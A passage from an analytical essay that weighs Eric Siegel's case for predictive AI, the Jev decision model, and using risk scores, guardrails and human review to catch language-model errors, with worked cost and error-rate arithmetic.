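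Another objection is that people's lives are hard to predict even with plenty of data. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams received detailed records on thousands of children up to age nine and tried to predict outcomes at age 15, such as the children's school grades and whether their families had faced eviction. The best models did only slightly better than a simple formula with four variables.

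Siegel could accept all of this. He says there is a limit to how accurate predictions can be, and argues that a company can profit from a model that is only somewhat better than guessing. Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with decisions about people's lives, such as whether a defendant gets bail, where that level of accuracy may not be good enough.

The harm a model's mistakes cause depends on how the model is used. Suppose that 1 percent of defendants would commit a violent crime if released, and that a court detains the top-scoring tenth using a model with a lift of 5. Of every 100 people it detains, 95 would not have committed a violent crime. The catalogue model makes the same proportion of mistakes, but each one costs the company $2 rather than depriving an innocent person of their freedom. The court also can't identify its mistakes, because it never finds out what the people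 it detained would have done.

So the two sides are often, but not always, discussing different uses. Siegel's column on the decision threshold lists whom to contact, whom to "incarcerate" and whom to "medicate" among the decisions that AI can drive. His general case for predictive AI relies on examples where mistakes do little harm, so it doesn't extend to incarceration or medication. Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism, in turn, gives a retailer little reason to stop ranking its customers.

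### Jev: a prediction model that needs no training data

In September 2026, a start-up called TypeSafe released Jev, a model that reads text but answers only in probabilities, choices and scores. TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, worked at OpenAI on the research behind ChatGPT. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) describes the model as taking "unstructured state in, typed probabilistic decisions out". For example, a company might give Jev a customer's emails and ask how likely that customer is to cancel. *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* (Copes, 2026) lists the three types of question it accepts: yes or no, a choice between options, and a position on a scale.

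Within a month TypeSafe had raised $870 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Jev creator TypeSafe closes $870M round at $7.5B valuation*). The company says about a third of the Fortune 500 use Jev but has not named them, according to a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg (杨, 2026, *决策模型 Jev 爆火，开发商 TypeSafe AI 估值已达 75 亿美元*). In the same report, Almeida complains that a model is useless for automation if it is as clever as Einstein 95 percent of the time and as foolish as Mr Bean the other 5 percent. Siegel has made almost the same complaint about language models.

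Siegel responded with two *Forbes* columns, which Machine Learning Times has reprinted: *Jev Fever: Predictive AI Is Superhot Again* and *Jev AI Will Make You Money – But Exactly How Much?* In the first title, he classes Jev as predictive AI, which is fair because he defines the category by use. The second title asks what he wants managers to ask about any predictive project, which is exactly how much money it will make.

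Jev's popularity supports Siegel's view that businesses often need decisions more than generated text. It is harder to reconcile with his late 2025 claim that a predictive project has to begin by training a model for the goal at hand, since Jev does not require that step. *The rise and fall of Jev hype* (Ewerlöf, 2026) describes Jev as "basically a general purpose classifier" that a company can use without much training data, but that is less useful because it lacks special training.

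Jev's price is no obstacle. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) lists it as $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. At 1,000 tokens per customer record, scoring all 100,000 customers in the catalogue example would cost $4.20, about as much as contacting two of them.

The scores may not be any good, because Jev was not trained on records of which of this company's customers bought last year, and an ordinary predictive model gets its lift from those records. Botmonster Tech also notes that, according to TypeSafe's documentation, Jev can't count, compare dates or do arithmetic. A model that ranks customers needs figures for how often and how recently each one has ordered, so the company would have to calculate these first and include them in the text.

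Almeida says that Jev "can't" hallucinate. It can't invent a court case, because it doesn't write sentences, but it can still give a wrong probability. Wrong probabilities can lose a company money even if Jev ranks customers well. If it gave every customer at least a 3 percent chance of buying, when the true average was 1 percent, a company using the 2 percent threshold would contact everyone and lose $100,000. TypeSafe says it trains its models to give well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 3 percent chance should happen about 3 percent of the time. But TypeSafe had published no benchmark scores for Jev when Botmonster Tech reviewed it.

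Jev therefore supports Siegel's definition of predictive AI more than it supports the methods he has spent his career teaching. If a general model can score customers as well as one trained on a company's own records, predictive AI will spread, but much of the specialist work of building models will disappear. A company with good records could test this cheaply by having Jev and its own model score last year's customers, without telling Jev who bought, and comparing the lift.

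## Can predictive models make language models reliable enough to use?

Siegel proposes using predictive AI to decide which of a language model's outputs a person should check before they take effect. He calls this "predictive intervention" and explains it in his early 2025 Machine Learning Times column, *How Predictive AI Will Solve GenAI's Deadly Reliability Problem*.

Banks already use predictive models to catch card fraud, and investigators look only at the payments a model scores as riskiest. To do the same for a chatbot, a company would have staff label its past answers as good or bad and train a model on those labels. A person would then review the riskiest new answers before they are sent.

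His example is a question-answering system that gets 5 percent of its answers wrong, too many for the company to launch it. He suggests that if people review the riskiest 15 percent of answers, the error rate customers see might fall to 1 percent. The other 85 percent go out unreviewed, so the company still gets most of the automation it wanted.

### The reliability layer

By late 2025 Siegel had expanded the idea into a "reliability layer". In the bubble column in Machine Learning Times, he writes that a successful pilot is only 5 percent of the way to a finished product, and that the rest of the work is finding out what goes wrong and adding a guardrail for each problem. Red Hat Developer's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026) defines a guardrail as any function that makes a yes-or-no decision about a piece of text, which can be as simple as checking whether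 it is longer than 100 characters.

Siegel's main example is Isa, an assistant that the communications company Twilio built for customer support and sales. Isa's guardrails hold a reply if, for instance, it contains a made-up web address or a promise to "check with my legal team". Twilio keeps adding guardrails, and people oversee each addition.

People also review the replies put on hold. Siegel expects these reviewers to have less to do as the guardrails improve, but he thinks any substantial job will need them indefinitely. Finally, he says each company must build a layer for its own project, which he calls "a consulting gig, not a technology install". As a consultant, Siegel has an interest in saying so, but a guardrail against misquoting Twilio's prices is clearly no use to a hospital. Building a layer for each project is expensive. In *AI Desperately Needs Guardrails. Building Them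 Won’t Be Easy*, Krass reports that MIT's Andrew McAfee considers most guardrails either too restrictive for the AI to do its job or too customised to scale easily.

Siegel calls combining predictive and generative AI "hybrid AI", and most of his other combinations use generative AI to help predictive AI. In Machine Learning Times' *5 Ways To Hybridize Predictive AI And Generative AI*, he suggests a chatbot that guides managers through a predictive project, and "large database models" that learn from a company's tables much as language models learn from text. Machine Learning Times' *2 More Ways To Hybridize Predictive AI And Generative AI* describes how the software vendor Bizom used three generative models to assess 10,000 photographs of shops, then used the results to train a much cheaper model that could handle millions.

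### From 5 percent to 1 percent

Siegel doesn't say how good the predictive model has to be, but readers can work it out from his numbers. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are bad. If only 10 of those are to reach customers, the 150 answers under review must include the other 40, and the reviewers must fix them all. Bad answers would then make up 26.7 percent of the reviewed answers, compared with 5 percent of the total, which is a lift of about 5.3. A perfect model would put all 50 bad answers under review, for a lift of 6.7.

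The result is much less impressive if the model or the reviewers fall short:

| How the 150 reviews go | Bad answers fixed | Bad answers reaching customers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers picked at random | 7.5 | 4.25% |
| Lift of 3, reviewers fix every error | 22.5 | 2.75% |
| Lift of 5.3, reviewers miss a fifth of the errors they see | 32 | 1.8% |
| Lift of 5.3, reviewers fix every error | 40 | 1% |

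Reviewers will probably miss some of the bad answers. Even with a lift of 5.3, 110 of the 150 answers they read are fine, so it is easy to stop paying attention. Siegel warns in the same column that people who don't already know the answer can't tell when generative AI has misled them. That applies to reviewers too, unless they look everything up.

The reviews also cost money. In Siegel's example, it takes 3.75 reviews to catch each error, or $15 if a review costs $4. If the company switches to a better language model that is wrong only 1 percent of the time, then with the same lift, 150 reviews catch 8 of the 10 errors, which is 18.75 reviews and $75 per error caught. Better models therefore weaken the case for review, unless the remaining errors are very expensive.

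The company doesn't have to keep reviewing 15 percent. The rule for catalogues also applies here. If a review costs $4 and a bad answer costs $100, people should check any answer with more than a 4 percent chance of being bad. As the language model improves, fewer answers will pass that threshold, which fits Siegel's expectation that human review will shrink without disappearing. But the $100 is a guess, because a chatbot's mistakes are hard to price.

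Predictive intervention also can't make a system reliable if it fails often. The best model on the banking support test, mentioned earlier, gets about four in ten cases wrong. If people reviewed 150 of 1,000 such cases, and all 150 were failures, about 250 failures would still get through. The method suits systems that are already nearly good enough, like the one in Siegel's example.

### Can a model spot the bad answers?

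In 2025 Siegel wrote that research on predicting hallucinations hadn't "made a dent outside the lab". At the end of that year, vLLM (2025), an open-source project for running language models, reported results for a detector that looks for unsupported words in an answer. It missed nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags were false alarms. In Siegel's example, missing nearly half would leave more than 2 percent of answers wrong, so the detector fell well short of what he needed. vLLM added a second model to check each flagged claim against the source, which removes false alarms but can't catch errors that the detector missed.

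The best evidence that Siegel's lift is achievable is from a paper published in October 2026. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, four other models that return probabilities instead of text, and OpenAI's general language model GPT-6 Sol. The tests used 9,852 items that earlier researchers had labelled for five kinds of error. The part most like Siegel's example has 2,675 responses that language models wrote from source documents. In that part, an error is a claim that the documents contradict or don't support.

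On these responses Jev caught 79.4 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 14.4 percent of the good ones. About 35 percent of the responses were bad, far more than in Siegel's example. But if each system's rates stayed the same when only 5 percent were bad, 1,000 answers would turn out like this:

| Checker | Answers to review | Bad answers caught, of 50 | Errors left | Reviews per error caught |
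|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegel's example | 150 | 40 | 1.0% | 3.8 |
| Jev | 177 | 40 | 1.0% | 4.4 |
| Perplexity's Decider | 65 | 34 | 1.6% | 1.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 321 | 47 | 0.3% | 6.8 |

Jev's lift of about 4.5 is very close to Siegel's figures, even though nobody had trained it for this task. So the example is realistic for answers that a system can compare with a document. However, the responses come from a dataset published in 2024, and newer language models may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

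Other kinds of error are much harder to catch. Jev missed 49 percent of the contradictions that researchers had inserted into documents, and 81 percent of those in step-by-step reasoning. When checking whether responses had broken an instruction, it wrongly flagged 56 percent of the good ones. At Siegel's 5 percent error rate, a company using Jev for this would have to review about 57 percent of all answers, at a lift of only 1.4. This is a serious problem for customer service, where many rules are instructions, such as staying on topic and not promising meetings.

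Liu and colleagues compare the systems by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad answers a system catches and the share of good answers it lets through. Siegel's example works out to about 84 percent, and none of the six systems reached that on any kind of error. A combination in which one model passed the answers it classified with the least confidence to another model scored 84.6 percent both on claims that the documents didn't support and on invented facts. The best combinations reached only about 73 percent on logical contradictions and 72 percent on broken instructions.

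A company also has to choose a threshold for its own task. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) found that on yes-or-no questions Jev ranks cases well but often gives a probability below 50 percent when the right answer is yes. A company that held back only the answers Jev rated as more likely bad than good would therefore miss errors that Jev ranked among the riskiest but scored below 50 percent. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (2026), written with Hamel Husain, Saha warns that people often keep the 50 percent threshold without checking whether it works for their task. Siegel's method is better in this respect because it selects the riskiest 15 percent whatever their scores.

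People also disagree about whether a general model can replace purpose-built guardrails. In October 2026, the software company Red Hat compared Jev with its own guardrails on safety performance, cost and speed in *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril et al., 2026). Ewerlöf cites the benchmark as evidence that Jev's lack of special training makes it less useful. That would support Siegel's advice to customise, though Red Hat helps develop guardrail software and so has an interest in the comparison.

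### Finding an error and fixing it

In his arithmetic, Siegel counts an error as fixed once it reaches a reviewer. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that a reviewer may not have enough evidence to correct it. They created 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims, made half of the answers wrong on purpose, and assumed that people had time to review 144. When they ranked the answers by risk alone, nearly all of the top 144 were wrong, which is close to the best possible detection, but the evidence supplied was enough to correct only about 43 of them. When the ranking also took account of how fixable and how serious each error was, nearly all of the top 144 were still wrong, and about 102 were correctable.

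No human reviewers took part. Instead, a fixed rule classed wrong numbers as correctable, because the right ones were in the table, but not overstated claims. The measure also doesn't count the benefit of withholding a bad answer, which is the first thing Siegel's reliability layer does. A customer is better off with no answer than with a false one, but someone then has to answer the question from scratch. Handling Siegel's 15 percent may therefore take more work than proofreading that share of the answers.

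### Which companies are doing it?

In early 2025 Siegel admitted that he hadn't seen much movement towards predictive intervention in business. His closest example was NLP Logix, a consultancy that predicts where automatic speech transcription is likely to fail, so that people can audit those parts. A year later, in the column on hybrid AI in Machine Learning Times, he wrote, "It's happening," and named five companies. He gave no results for any of them, such as an error rate before and after, the share of cases that people review, or the money saved.

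NextGen Healthcare is the most convincing case. Its system uses a language model to complete insurance claims, and a predictive model then estimates the risk that the insurer will deny each one, so that a person can review the riskiest before submission. This suits prediction well because insurers rule on every claim, which gives the company a steady supply of labelled examples. By contrast, a chatbot's owner often never learns that an answer was wrong. But insurers also deny claims for reasons unrelated to the language model, so the predictive model doesn't only predict the language model's mistakes.

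Twilio's Isa holds risky replies for people to review, but it is less clear that a predictive model chooses which ones. Siegel used Isa to illustrate guardrails in a 2025 column, then presented it with nearly the same details in a 2026 column, under a heading about predictive taming. He doesn't mention a risk score for each reply in either column.

He says even less about HP and Salesforce. For HP he gives only the title of a talk, which describes a reliability layer "in production". Salesforce's project looks for AI agents that may cause a security breach and, according to the title of the company's talk, uses unsupervised learning. This method typically picks out unusual behaviour instead of training on labelled examples of known errors, which is a reasonable way to look for rare breaches.

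The HP, Salesforce and NextGen talks all took place at HYBRID AI 2026, an event at Siegel's own conference. They show that some practitioners are interested in the approach, and one at HP says it is in use. But talks from a conference devoted to hybrid AI can't show how common the approach is.

Instacart doesn't belong on the list because, as Siegel describes it, the example involves no language model whose output needs checking. It is still a good use of predictive AI. When a grocery item is out of stock, the company predicts which replacement the customer will accept and, if it is confident enough, makes the swap without asking.

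### The alternatives

A company could instead wait for better language models. These would at first make predictive intervention practical for systems that now fail too often, and later make it less necessary. A language model could also learn to flag its own likely mistakes. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer when they are likely to be right and to refer other cases to people. Their method gave a better balance between the number of questions answered and the number of mistakes than several other training methods, including on unfamiliar kinds of task. If this works well enough in business, a company may not need a separate predictive model.

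Where automatic verification is possible, it is better than a predictive model or a human reviewer. Software can look up a price, open a web address or run a piece of code without first estimating the probability of an error. Such checks could catch two of the errors Siegel lists for Isa, wrong prices and fictional web addresses. A company should use them first and keep its reviewers for things that software can't look up, such as whether a reply dealt with what the customer wanted.

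Siegel recommends starting with the remaining alternative, a second language model. In the bubble column, he suggests using it as a "guardrail manager" that reviews everything the first model produces, decides what to hold back, and proposes new guardrails for people to approve. He says this simple design can be enough for many projects.

Specialised models are far cheaper. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, checking 1,000 of the document-based responses cost about $4.10 with GPT-6 Sol and 8 cents with Jev. *General Decision Models (2026)*, a benchmark of 36 datasets, also found that the best specialised models match language models that reason before answering, and give more trustworthy probabilities. But running either GPT-6 Sol or Jev costs very little compared with human review. In the 1,000-answer example, GPT-6 Sol sends people 144 more answers than Jev does, which adds about $576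 at $4 per review. It also catches about seven more errors, at roughly $80 each, which is worth paying if a bad answer costs $100 but not if it costs $50.

GPT-6 Sol was also much better than Jev at detecting broken instructions, with a balanced accuracy of 78.9 percent compared with Jev's 61.8 percent. But it made 69 percent of its errors with at least 90 percent confidence, so reviewing only its low-confidence verdicts would miss most of the errors.

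Language models have other weaknesses as reviewers. Krass describes tests by Lech Mazur in which the worst models, when choosing between options, picked the first more than 60 percent of the time regardless of quality. A model that checks its own work may also repeat its mistake. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself? (2026)* tested this with a small model, Qwen-7B, by holding back the 20 percent of its answers it trusted least. On the ARC-Challenge test, the error rate among the remaining answers was 27.1 percent with self-checking and 36.9 percent with a simpler measure of confidence. The difference was smaller on TruthfulQA, whose questions involve many popular misconceptions, with error rates of 39.5 and 44.4 percent.

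Siegel defines predictive AI by its use, so he can count a language model that scores answers for risk. That makes his prediction that reliability will be predictive AI's "next killer app" easier to fulfil. A company with thousands of labelled outcomes, like NextGen's claims, still has good reason to train its own model. A company launching its first chatbot has no such records and would do better to start with automatic checks and a second language model.
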